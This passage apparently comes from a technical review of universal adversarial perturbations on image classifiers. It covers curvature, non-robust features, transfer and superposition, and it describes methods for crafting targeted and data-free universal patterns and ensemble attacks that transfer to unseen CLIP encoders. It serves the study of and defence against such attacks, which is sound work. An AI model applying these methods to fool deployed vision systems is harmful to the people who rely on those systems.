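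The high fooling rate is hard to explain with the simplest flat model, in which each image has only one flat decision boundary nearby. Random vectors would then point away from the boundary half the time, so on average they would fool the network on at most half the images. Several flat boundaries on different sides of an image could also produce a higher rate, since each CIFAR-10 image has nine other labels it could be pushed toward. But the subspace of normals, which contains the directions of the nearest boundaries, gave worse perturbations.

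Plots of the decision boundary also support the curved model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted slices of input space containing the normal to the boundary near an image and a universal perturbation made by the 2017 algorithm. The boundaries of CaffeNet and LeNet curved strongly around the image in these slices but were almost flat in slices along a random direction. Nothing in the algorithm selects for curvature, so its perturbations apparently lie in curved directions because a single vector there can change the classification of many images.

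The five GoogLeNet patterns left open whether nearly perpendicular patterns might all work because of one common part. Random draws from the curved subspace help answer this because two independent draws have no built-in common part. The examples that the researchers compared had inner products below 0.1 after scaling to length 1. A single cause is still possible, because each draw has some component along the most curved direction, and such a component can work with either sign.

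Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured how much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation lies in such a subspace. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and they took the 200 directions along which LeNet's boundary is most curved for many images at once. A random vector's component in this subspace has about 25 percent of the vector's length. The figure was 64 percent for perturbations tailored to individual images and 10 percent for the difference between two photographs. LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than to noise perpendicular to it. The network is therefore sensitive to directions in which natural images differ relatively little, which helps explain why a perturbation can change the network's classification and still be hard to see.

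### Two networks, similar subspaces

The curved subspaces of different networks also overlap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared LeNet's subspace with that of Network in Network (NiN), another convolutional classifier trained on CIFAR-10, by computing principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those two, and so on. For two identical planes, both angles are zero. A wall and a floor share the line where they meet, so they have one angle of zero and one of 90 degrees.

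The first few angles between LeNet's subspace and NiN's were very small, much smaller than those between random subspaces. The networks therefore share some of their most curved directions, though not necessarily all of them. On ImageNet, the researchers took a fixed direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace and found that VGG-16's boundary was usually positively curved along it too. This would explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks. Neither this finding nor the transfer results show whether the shared directions come from the data or from the convolutional design.

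### Is curvature really the cause?

Later work has criticized the curvature measurements. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) derives the curvature of a decision boundary from first principles and tests earlier formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by several orders of magnitude in some of these tests.

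The fault in that formula is limited. Keeping only the part of the Hessian parallel to the boundary means removing the part along the normal, which requires a normal of length 1. The printed formula, which also appears in the 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues, doesn't scale the normal to that length. The result is right for directions parallel to the boundary but has a spurious value along the normal. If the researchers' code had the same fault, some of the "most curved" directions could have been normal vectors. If the code scaled the normal correctly, the mistake in print matters little. Paiton and colleagues also report errors for an older formula that does include the scaling, but those errors are exactly what one extra zero among the curvatures would produce. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, for example, every curvature should be 0.1, and the average error is 0.01. They acknowledge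 that the earlier measurements may have been correct for the cases studied.

Random vectors from the subspace identified with the 100 Hessians make good universal perturbations, with a fooling rate of nearly 85 percent. That result holds whatever the Hessians measured, but the claim that curvature explains it depends on the formula.

Fawzi and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues both found that, averaged over all directions, boundaries near natural images curve away from the image more than around it. This is compatible with the curved theorem, which needs the boundary to curve around the image (positive curvature) only in a small shared subspace. Most directions are nearly flat, and in the average, those that curve away can outweigh the few that curve around the image.

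### What the shared directions do for the network

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a robust classifier would have to suppress the shared curved directions. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr argued that suppressing them would damage the classifier, because it uses those directions to classify inputs.

They looked for curved directions separately for each label. To find the directions for "frog", for example, they took images with other labels, pushed each one to the boundary with "frog", and averaged the Hessians there. They then added varying amounts of each direction to randomly chosen test images and recorded the network's score for "frog". In NiN, one such direction looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. Adding these stripes to an image of a deer makes the network classify it as "frog", and the same happens with most other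 images. Another direction makes the network classify frogs as something else.

Two regularities stood out in the score curves. They had nearly the same shape for most images, differing mainly in their starting height. This means that the score is approximately a sum of two separate parts,

$$F(x) \approx G(x_{\text{along}}) + H(x_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $x_{\text{along}}$ is the amount of the direction present in the image and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else. If so, a given change along the direction alters the score by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the image, which is what a universal perturbation needs. The curves were also roughly symmetric, so that both adding and subtracting the stripes raised the "frog" score. This is the round room again, where a person who turns either left or right meets the wall.

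Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry arises because contrast often reverses in natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a network has to respond to both a pattern and its negative. Handwritten digits always have the same contrast, and networks trained on them did not always show the symmetry.

These directions could also explain the "dominant labels" that universal patterns tend to produce. If a direction raises one label's score whatever the image, a pattern along it will send most images to that label. This explanation doesn't require the label to occupy an unusually large region of input space, as the 2017 paper suggested it does.

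Jetley and colleagues tested whether the networks rely on these directions for ordinary images by projecting images onto small subspaces, which keeps the parts of each image along certain directions and deletes the rest. The networks often kept much of their accuracy with only the most curved directions for each label, and it made little difference whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions were far less useful. Perturbations from three attack methods, including the 2017 universal patterns, lay mostly in the same subspaces that gave high accuracy.

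The researchers also restricted an attack called DeepFool to one subspace at a time. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the smallest perturbation that moves an input across the decision boundary. It needed large perturbations in subspaces that contributed little to classification, and small ones succeeded only when it had access to the directions that the network used to classify.

One finding from Jetley and colleagues complicates the contrast between curved and flat models. They got nearly the same pattern of accuracy when they ordered directions by the singular values of DeepFool perturbations, which approximate the normals, instead of by curvature. Normals and curved directions therefore seem to overlap more than the two theorems would suggest. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found something similar in a larger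 network, ResNet-18. They studied the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The direction in which the loss rises fastest had an average inner product of 0.43 with the direction in which it curves most, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Yet on LeNet, random vectors from the curved subspace fooled the network far more often than random vectors from the normals' subspace. Neither of the two papers that compare these subspaces reports the angles between them. The evidence that a small shared subspace exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that curvature makes it vulnerable.

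### What happens when an image loses detail

If classification and attacks use the same directions, a defence that deletes some of those directions should reduce accuracy, and attacks should still work along the ones that remain. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet by shrinking ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. They computed a DeepFool perturbation for each of 2,000 photographs at full resolution, then shrank and enlarged the perturbed photographs. The table shows the network's accuracy on unperturbed photographs and the fooling rate for perturbations at one, five and ten times their original strength.

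| Pixels per side | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original strength | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (full size) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking photographs to 200 pixels blocks two thirds of the DeepFool attacks and lowers accuracy by two points. But DeepFool perturbations only just cross the boundary, so almost any disturbance can stop them from working. When they are made ten times stronger, their fooling rate recovers to 88.30 percent even at 100 pixels, where accuracy has fallen to 48.10 percent. They are still faint, with a length of about 380 compared with 26,000 for a typical photograph. Random noise of that length would do very little, since noise five times as long fooled the similar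 CaffeNet on only 10 percent of photographs.

Jetley and colleagues also designed an attack for the network with the shrinking step included, and report that it was as effective as the original attack on the undefended network. The tenfold increase is therefore an obstacle only to an attacker who can't adapt to the shrinking step. At the original strength, the fooling rate rises as the photographs get smaller, although less of the perturbation survives. Some of these label changes probably come from the loss of detail, so the table understates the protection.

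### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Jetley and colleagues describe accuracy and vulnerability as "two sides of the same coin". Part of this is true of any classifier, because a direction that never changes the scores is useless for both classifying and attacking. In the two-coordinate linear classifier, $w$ was the only direction that mattered for either. The more informative findings are that a small number of directions account for much of both the accuracy and the vulnerability, that they affect the scores in nearly the same way for every image, and that they look meaningless to a person.

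How fragile a network is depends on how far inputs lie from the boundary along the shared directions, not just on its use of those directions. If a linear classifier separates two groups of points by a wide gap, the direction across the gap is still the best one to attack, but a small perturbation along it doesn't change the classification.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) agree with Jetley and colleagues about the directions but give reasons to doubt that these are fixed. They trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which distinguished the two classes. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 along the shortest route perpendicular to it. On ImageNet photographs, networks were most sensitive to low frequencies, the broad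 patterns of light and dark. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image, the sensitive directions moved to the high frequencies. The networks had therefore learned these directions from the data, rather than the architecture alone determining them.

A network can also learn to classify images without some of these directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 training images with the high frequencies removed. It became largely insensitive to high frequencies but still classified about 90 percent of test images correctly. Jetley and colleagues, by contrast, had removed directions from the input of a network that already relied on them. A network trained without those directions can learn to make better use of others.

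Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network robust, trains the network on images that an attack has perturbed. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, it works by a similar mechanism, where small changes to the training images can make a network ignore whole groups of directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarial training also makes the loss much less curved. Curvature brings the boundary closer. Suppose an image changes label when its loss has risen by 1, and the loss initially rises by 1 per unit of distance. The boundary is 1 away if the slope stays constant, but only 0.5 away if the slope increases by 4 per unit of distance. To test whether lower curvature causes the robustness or is only a side effect of adversarial training, the researchers trained networks on ordinary images with a penalty for curvature. They then attacked every network on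 CIFAR-10 with perturbations tailored to each image, under an L∞ limit of 8.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet | Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

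The penalty alone gave most of the robustness of adversarial training, so curvature is at least part of the cause of vulnerability to tailored perturbations. Every robust network in the table also lost ordinary accuracy, as Jetley and colleagues would expect, with losses between 7 and 16 percentage points.

Robustness to smaller perturbations requires a smaller loss of accuracy. Paiton and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 95.3 to 90.8 percent. On 100 test images with colour values from 0 to 1, it raised accuracy under perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.25 from about 2 percent to 80 percent. They also found that the training method affects the distance to the decision boundary, and the boundary's curvature, far more than the architecture does.

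Jetley and colleagues are therefore right that these networks classify images along the directions that attackers use, and that blocking those directions after training reduces accuracy. Their results do not show how much accuracy a network must lose if it is trained to be robust from the start. The measured losses vary with the network, training method and attack size, and none is a proven minimum.

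If the curved theorem explains universal perturbations correctly, flattening the boundary should weaken them even more than it weakens tailored ones. Universal perturbations move most images almost parallel to their nearest boundary, so without curvature many images would never cross it, whereas a tailored perturbation can still follow the shortest path to a flat boundary.

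## Which features a universal image pattern contains

Jetley and colleagues found that networks classify ordinary photographs along the same directions that attackers exploit. If so, a perturbation that makes a network label deer as frogs should contain features associated with frogs in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this using perturbations tailored to each image. They trained new networks on images in which only the perturbations matched the labels. When other researchers repeated the test with universal patterns, the new networks learned far less.

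### Features that are predictive but easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Take two classes, with the label $y = 1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also non-robust if an attacker who may add a small perturbation $\delta$ can reverse that tendency:

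$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0 .$$

Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. In the worst case it is still 0.9 for cats and −0.9 for dogs, so it is robust. A second feature averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. In the worst case it averages −0.3 for cats and 0.3 for dogs, so it indicates the wrong animal. A network trained only for accuracy will use both features.

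To find out whether real perturbations contain such features, the researchers picked a new label at random for each training image in CIFAR-10. They perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it that label, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with deer labelled "frog" and ships labelled "cat". They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images. The new network classified 63.3 percent of these correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original data. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have done no better than guessing.

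Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could explain part of this. With random labels, the robust feature in the example above is initially unrelated to the new label, but the perturbation shifts it by 0.1 toward that label, and a network can learn from this small shift. A linear classifier that Goh trained on robust features alone reached 23.5 percent accuracy.

A second version of the experiment guards against leakage. Ilyas and colleagues gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so that robust features became associated with that label. In the example, the correlation with the new label would be −0.9 even after the perturbation. A network that relied on robust features would therefore do badly on clean images, and Goh's linear classifier got only 6.8 percent right, which is worse than guessing. The full network still reached 43.7 percent. In *Discussion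 and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that leakage affects the version with random labels and base their main claim on the second version. That seems right, because the 43.7 percent is strong evidence that tailored perturbations contain non-robust features, while the 63.3 percent from the random-label version overstates how much those features contribute.

If the weakness comes from the data, networks of different designs should share it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

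Evidence is mixed for the prediction that removing the non-robust features from the data also removes the weakness. The researchers altered the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under tailored attacks with an L∞ limit of 3, a network trained on the altered images kept 42.2 percent accuracy, against 3.7 percent for one trained on the originals. With a limit of 8, the network trained on the altered images kept only 2.0 percent, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 percent. They found that the network trained on the altered images had learned new non-robust features from them.

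### Weaknesses peculiar to one network

Some adversarial perturbations contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that exploit flaws of a single classifier. The method pushes one network toward the wrong label while keeping a group of similarly trained networks on the right one. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such perturbations, the new networks reached 11.3 percent accuracy with random labels and 7.8 percent with shifted ones. With ordinary perturbations, their networks had reached 62.0 and 33.4 percent.

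They then measured how common these "bugs" are in ordinary attacks. For each successful perturbation, they checked whether it also changed the output of four networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. About 64 percent of the perturbations had little effect on the other networks when the L∞ limit was 1, compared with 0.2 percent when it was 8. Bugs were also fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 86 percent of the images with bugs went back to their original label, while ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label 95 percent of the time.

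Crawford and colleagues studied only tailored perturbations, but universal patterns usually have limits of 8 or 10, where bugs were rare. A universal pattern also has to work against thousands of different backgrounds, which a fragile bug is unlikely to do. (Superposition, the overlap of feature directions inside a network, is a rival account of where adversarial weaknesses come from.)

Whether a non-robust feature is useful also depends on how a network is trained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of images. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one style of training. This weakens the idea that the features are simply "in the data", though the relabelling result still holds for networks trained on labels.

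### The image as background noise

A universal pattern can be studied apart from any image, because it is the same for all of them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, fed a network the image alone, the pattern alone and the two added together. They treated the 1,000 scores that an ImageNet network gives each input as a vector and compared these vectors using the Pearson correlation,

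$$r(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y},$$

which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together across the labels and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

They first tried the measure on pairs of photographs. In one pair, the network's scores for the sum of the two photographs had a correlation of 0.88 with its scores for a picture of a rabbit and 0.19 with those for the other picture, and it labelled the sum "wood rabbit". They repeated this with 1,000 random pairs. In 445 of them, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96 percent of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation.

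Zhang and colleagues next made a universal pattern that pushed images toward "sea lion" on VGG-19. The scores for the perturbed image followed the scores for the pattern, and their correlation with the scores for the clean image was close to 0. Random noise changed the scores much less. Even with a typical size of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than twice the pattern's limit of 10, it left a correlation of 0.91 with the clean image's scores. The researchers concluded that the pattern contains the dominant features and that the image behaves like noise added to the pattern. An untargeted universal pattern also dominated the scores, but less strongly.

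By contrast, when a model was shown a tailored perturbation on its own, its scores were largely unrelated to its scores for the perturbed image. The scores for the perturbed image still resembled those for the clean image, even though the label had changed. This suggests that a tailored perturbation works by combining with details of its particular image, which a universal pattern cannot do.

The correlation shows which input dominates the output, but not why. Imagine a network in which the scores for the image and the pattern simply add up, and suppose that the two sets of scores are unrelated and the pattern's are spread $s$ times as widely. The correlations with the sum would then be

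$$r_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad r_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} .$$

With $s = 3$, these are 0.95 and 0.32. The image would look like noise even though the network had fully represented it and the pattern had only outweighed it. Zhang and colleagues go further and say that the pattern corrupts the image's features until the network can't recognise them. That may be true, but output scores alone can't establish it. They also don't identify the features in the pattern or show whether those features lie along a few directions in a hidden layer.

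### A targeted attack without the training images

If the image is only background, an attacker should be able to make a universal pattern using unrelated photographs. Zhang and colleagues started with a blank pattern, added it to 32 random photographs and calculated which small change to the pattern would most increase the score for the target label. They made that change, rescaled the pattern to the L∞ limit of 10 and repeated these steps 1,000 times. Once a photograph's target score exceeded all its other scores by a set margin, that photograph stopped influencing the pattern, so the remaining steps concentrated on photographs that had not reached the margin.

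The choice of photographs used to make the patterns hardly affected how well they worked. Patterns made with ImageNet training images caused GoogLeNet to assign the target label to 59.9 percent of test images, averaged over eight targets. For patterns made with three other collections, including one of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, the figures were 59.8, 58.9 and 60.0 percent. On close inspection, the patterns aimed at "sea lion" show shapes like sea lions.

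But photographs were not quite equivalent to noise as backgrounds, since random noise and white images both produced weaker patterns. Presumably, a pattern has to be constructed against the edges and textures of real scenes to override them later. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses no photographs and gets this variety from generated samples that contain a broad range of patterns.

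### Faint birds, cars and mushrooms

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, looked more closely at what the patterns contain. They used a ResNet-18 network and ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds, boats and fungi. They made tailored and universal perturbations with the same algorithm, targets and L2 limit (about 1,500, on the scale where the 2017 patterns had a limit of 2,000). The two kinds differed only in whether a perturbation had to work on one image or on many.

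When magnified, the tailored perturbations looked like static, but the universal ones contained recognisable dog and cat heads, birds, outlines of cars and trucks, and mushrooms. To check whether the network responds to these parts, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares from each pattern, scaled them to equal strength and used each one alone as an attack. The most successful squares were those in which a person could most easily make out the target.

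The bird's head produces most of the pattern's effect, but the less recognisable areas also contribute. In patterns made under an L∞ limit, blanking out the weakest squares lowered the success rate, and so did replacing them with copies of the strongest ones.

Universal patterns also often worked after being shifted, whereas tailored perturbations shifted by more than eight pixels did no better than chance. Park and colleagues explain why this is to be expected. A universal pattern should work on a photograph that has been shifted to the left, since that is just another photograph. If the network ignores shifts, moving the whole perturbed picture back to the right doesn't change its output. The picture is now the original photograph with a shifted pattern, so the shifted pattern should work too. Tolerance to shifts is therefore mostly a consequence of being universal, not separate evidence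 about the features.

Two universal patterns can be nearly perpendicular and still exploit the same feature, for example if both contain the same bird's head in different places. Park and colleagues doubt that the inner product of pixels is the right way to compare patterns. Their own patterns for a given target looked alike from run to run, and when they added a penalty for producing similar activations, the same motifs mostly reappeared in new positions. The five GoogLeNet patterns of 2017 were nearly perpendicular, but they may still share features. The estimate of at least a hundred dimensions for the GoogLeNet patterns applies to input space, and the number of distinct features could be much smaller.

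### What a pattern loses by serving many images

Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with random labels and found that a new network learned less from universal patterns than from tailored perturbations, which look like static. This was true even though universal patterns contain recognisable birds and cars. A network trained on images with tailored perturbations classified 74.5 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 23.2 percent for one trained on images with universal patterns. With ten labels, guessing gives 10 percent. The gap was similar under an L∞ limit (78.7 against 26.5 percent) and on CIFAR-10 (64.3 against 23.3 percent).

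They then varied how many images each perturbation had to work for. These networks all used the same training settings, so the last figure differs slightly from the best result of 23.2 percent.

| Images each perturbation had to serve | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from requiring a perturbation to work on any other images at all, which fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that tailored perturbations depend on details of their own image. Splitting a perturbation's strength between two images does not explain the loss, because tailored perturbations at half strength taught a new network slightly more than full-strength ones did, giving 76.6 percent accuracy. The variety of the images does not explain it either, because accuracy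 rose only to 27.1 percent when a pattern had to work only on images from a single narrow class, such as terriers.

Recognisable shapes became obvious only when a single pattern was used for about 64 images or more, and by then most of the useful signal was gone.

Low accuracy might also result from repetition. A network that sees the same bird's head on thousands of training images can learn to detect that exact picture, which never occurs in a real photograph. Park and colleagues partly addressed this by using a larger number of separately computed patterns. This helped only marginally, but the patterns probably resembled one another. Repetition can hardly explain the drop in accuracy from one image to two, because each pair still had a different perturbation.

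Leakage is a more serious concern than for tailored perturbations because there is so little accuracy to explain. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of an adversarially trained network, using images with universal patterns made under the L∞ limit. It reached 22.3 percent, compared with 26.5 percent for a network trained from scratch. Robust features could thus account for about three quarters of the accuracy above chance, but two other results suggest that they don't account for all of it. With shifted labels, where robust features mislead, accuracy was still 19.1 percent. An adversarially trained network also did not respond to a universal pattern at any amplification they tried, although it did respond to a pattern made for it. The faint bird's head therefore seems to be mostly a non-robust feature, even though a person can recognise it.

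Universal patterns are a biased sample of the features a network uses. Because they must work on every image, they favor features that affect the network regardless of what else is in the image, and these happen to be easier for people to recognize. Perturbations tailored to single images show that the network also uses a lot of predictive detail that looks like static to people and hardly appears in universal patterns. Someone who inspected only the universal patterns would find birds and mushrooms, and might overestimate how closely the network's cues resemble ours.

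### Why the transfer results seem to conflict

Park and colleagues also found that universal patterns transfer less well than tailored perturbations. They tested both on a second ResNet-18 and on a VGG-16, counting only images on which the perturbation had fooled the original network. Tailored perturbations produced the target label more often for all ten targets. The 2017 patterns, however, had seemed to transfer well, fooling each of the other networks they were tested on at least 39 percent of the time.

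The two studies used different measures and baselines. The 2017 figure includes any change of label and is high compared with random noise. Park and colleagues counted only changes to the chosen label and compared universal patterns with tailored perturbations. Zhang and colleagues reported both counts for the same "sea lion" patterns, which shows how much the result depends on which changes are counted.

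| Pattern made on | Tested on | Any label change | Changed to "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1% | 1.6% |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 54.8% | 0.01% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | 34.9% | 0.3% |

Except between the two closely related VGG networks, the patterns changed 35 to 60 percent of labels but almost never to "sea lion". They evidently disturb other networks without containing anything those networks classify as a sea lion. A high untargeted transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that two networks share the features an attacker put into a pattern. The two networks may share only a sensitivity to strong artificial textures.

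Targeted patterns can transfer to new models if they are made to work on many models at once. Huang and colleagues, whose untargeted pattern disrupted nine unseen CLIP encoders, also used a pool of 64 other encoders to make patterns aimed at a phrase of the attacker's choice. On average, the nine unseen encoders matched 57 percent of perturbed ImageNet pictures to that phrase rather than to any of the dataset's 1,000 labels. So these models share features specific enough for a pattern to convey a chosen meaning, and the sea lion patterns probably failed because each was fitted too closely to one network.

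### Buildings, book covers and cheese

The universal patterns of CLIP models look different from those of ImageNet classifiers. Many of the untargeted patterns that Huang and colleagues made look like buildings interspersed with shapes that resemble letters, though the researchers had expected them to be meaningless to a person. As they used more encoders to make a pattern, the shapes became clearer and the attack became stronger. Park and colleagues saw a similar gain in legibility when they used more images to make a pattern.

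How the patterns look depends on what the encoders have learned. When Huang and colleagues used encoders further trained on aerial and satellite pictures, the patterns looked like those pictures, even when they were computed on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The content therefore came from the encoders, not from the images used in the attack.

The encoders themselves rarely classify the patterns as buildings. One CLIP encoder, a vision transformer, labelled 88 percent of perturbed CIFAR-10 images "ship" and 99 percent of perturbed CIFAR-100 images "ray", the fish. Its three most common labels for a collection of food pictures were cheese plate, grilled cheese sandwich and cheesecake, and its most common label for a collection of scenes was "cheese factory". Huang and colleagues conclude that people and encoders recognise different things in the patterns. But the encoder could only assign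 labels from each collection's list, and the food list contains no buildings, so some of these labels may only be the closest available match.

Captions are not limited to a fixed list of labels, and they suggest that people and models agree more about what a pattern contains than the labels imply. Huang and colleagues show three scenes with an untargeted pattern added, each captioned by four systems. Eight of the twelve captions describe a book or album cover, and several of the others contain garbled titles or names. "Dust jacket" was also the encoder's second most common prediction on ImageNet. The models may be responding to the letter-like shapes that people also notice, although three examples are too few to be sure.

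*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes universal perturbations as typically uninterpretable. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. The paper uses this tool to find features in vision transformers and change them one at a time. The same tool could test the book-cover explanation. If that explanation is right, the pattern should strengthen features for printed text in most images, and suppressing those features should make the captions describe the original scene again.

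## Interference between features packed into too few dimensions

Non-robust features are patterns in the training data, but a network might also be vulnerable because of how it stores features, whatever those features are. When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions (superposition), a change in one feature also shifts the readings of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls these unwanted shifts interference, studies how they arise, and suggests that attackers could exploit them.

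### How a narrow layer holds extra features

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrow layer and then recover it. Each number is the strength of one feature. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where $x$ holds $n$ features, $h$ has only $m$ dimensions, and $b$ is a list of learned constants called biases. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's reading of that feature is

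$$W_i\cdot h = \|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j ,$$

and the sum on the right is the interference.

Without the ReLU, the network gives perpendicular directions to the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, because the error from overlaps would outweigh the benefit of storing more. The ReLU lets the network store more features if they are sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features when they were always active and four when they were absent 80 percent of the time. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

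In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each vector has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two false positive ones but also lowers the correct reading. This fails when several features are active at once, so it works only for sparse features. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

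### Adding up a hundred small overlaps

Biases can filter out interference from a few features, but an attacker can change many features at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target direction by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. The attacker changes each feature by 0.05, up or down, whichever raises the target's reading. Each change raises the reading by only 0.005, but together they raise it by 0.5. A bias of −0.2 is enough to cancel the interference from any one feature at full strength, which is 0.1, but it leaves 0.3 of the interference from the attack.

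How much the attacker gains from interference depends on how the size of the changes is limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, changing the target alone moves its reading by 0.05, while changing all 101 features moves it by 0.55, eleven times as far. Under an L2 limit, the gain is modest. The hundred small changes to the other features have a combined length of 0.5, and they move the target's reading as far as a change of 0.5 to the target alone. The best mixture of the two with the same combined length moves it by 0.71.

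In general, if $n$ unit directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, interference makes the best L2 attack on a linear reading $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as strong, so the squared error grows in proportion to $n/m$, the number of features per dimension. (The example corresponds to 101 features in about 50 dimensions.) This fits the measurements of Elhage and colleagues, who found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

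The weights determine how much features overlap, so in a linear layer the same perturbation changes the target feature's reading by 0.5 on every input. Elhage and colleagues relied on this when ordinary attack methods struggled with ReLUs that were off 99 percent of the time. They calculated one attack per feature from the weights alone and used the most damaging one. Each candidate was a fixed vector, like a universal perturbation, but they did not measure how many inputs each vector could disrupt.

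Nonlinearity weakens the argument in two ways. First, if the target's reading starts at −0.8, raising it by 0.5 leaves it negative, so the ReLU still outputs zero. Second, the attacker of a deep network controls pixels, not features, and which units are active depends on the photograph, so a pattern that raises a feature in one photograph may lower it in another. Interference produces a universal perturbation only if enough of the pushes stay in the direction the attacker wants across photographs.

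A perturbation that works on every input does not show that superposition is responsible. The two-coordinate classifier described at the start had a universal direction but no superposition. A network with plenty of dimensions could also give 100 features a weight of 0.1 each toward the target because each one weakly predicts it. That network would respond to the attack exactly as the crowded network does.

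The two cases differ in whether the weights help the network do its task. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) proposes removing each connection between features and measuring the effect on the network's error. The error increases only if the connection was useful rather than a by-product of crowding. This is practical in a toy model, but a large model has far too many pairs of features to test. Another option is to change how crowded the layer is and see whether the vulnerability changes with it.

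### Predicting attacks in a toy classifier

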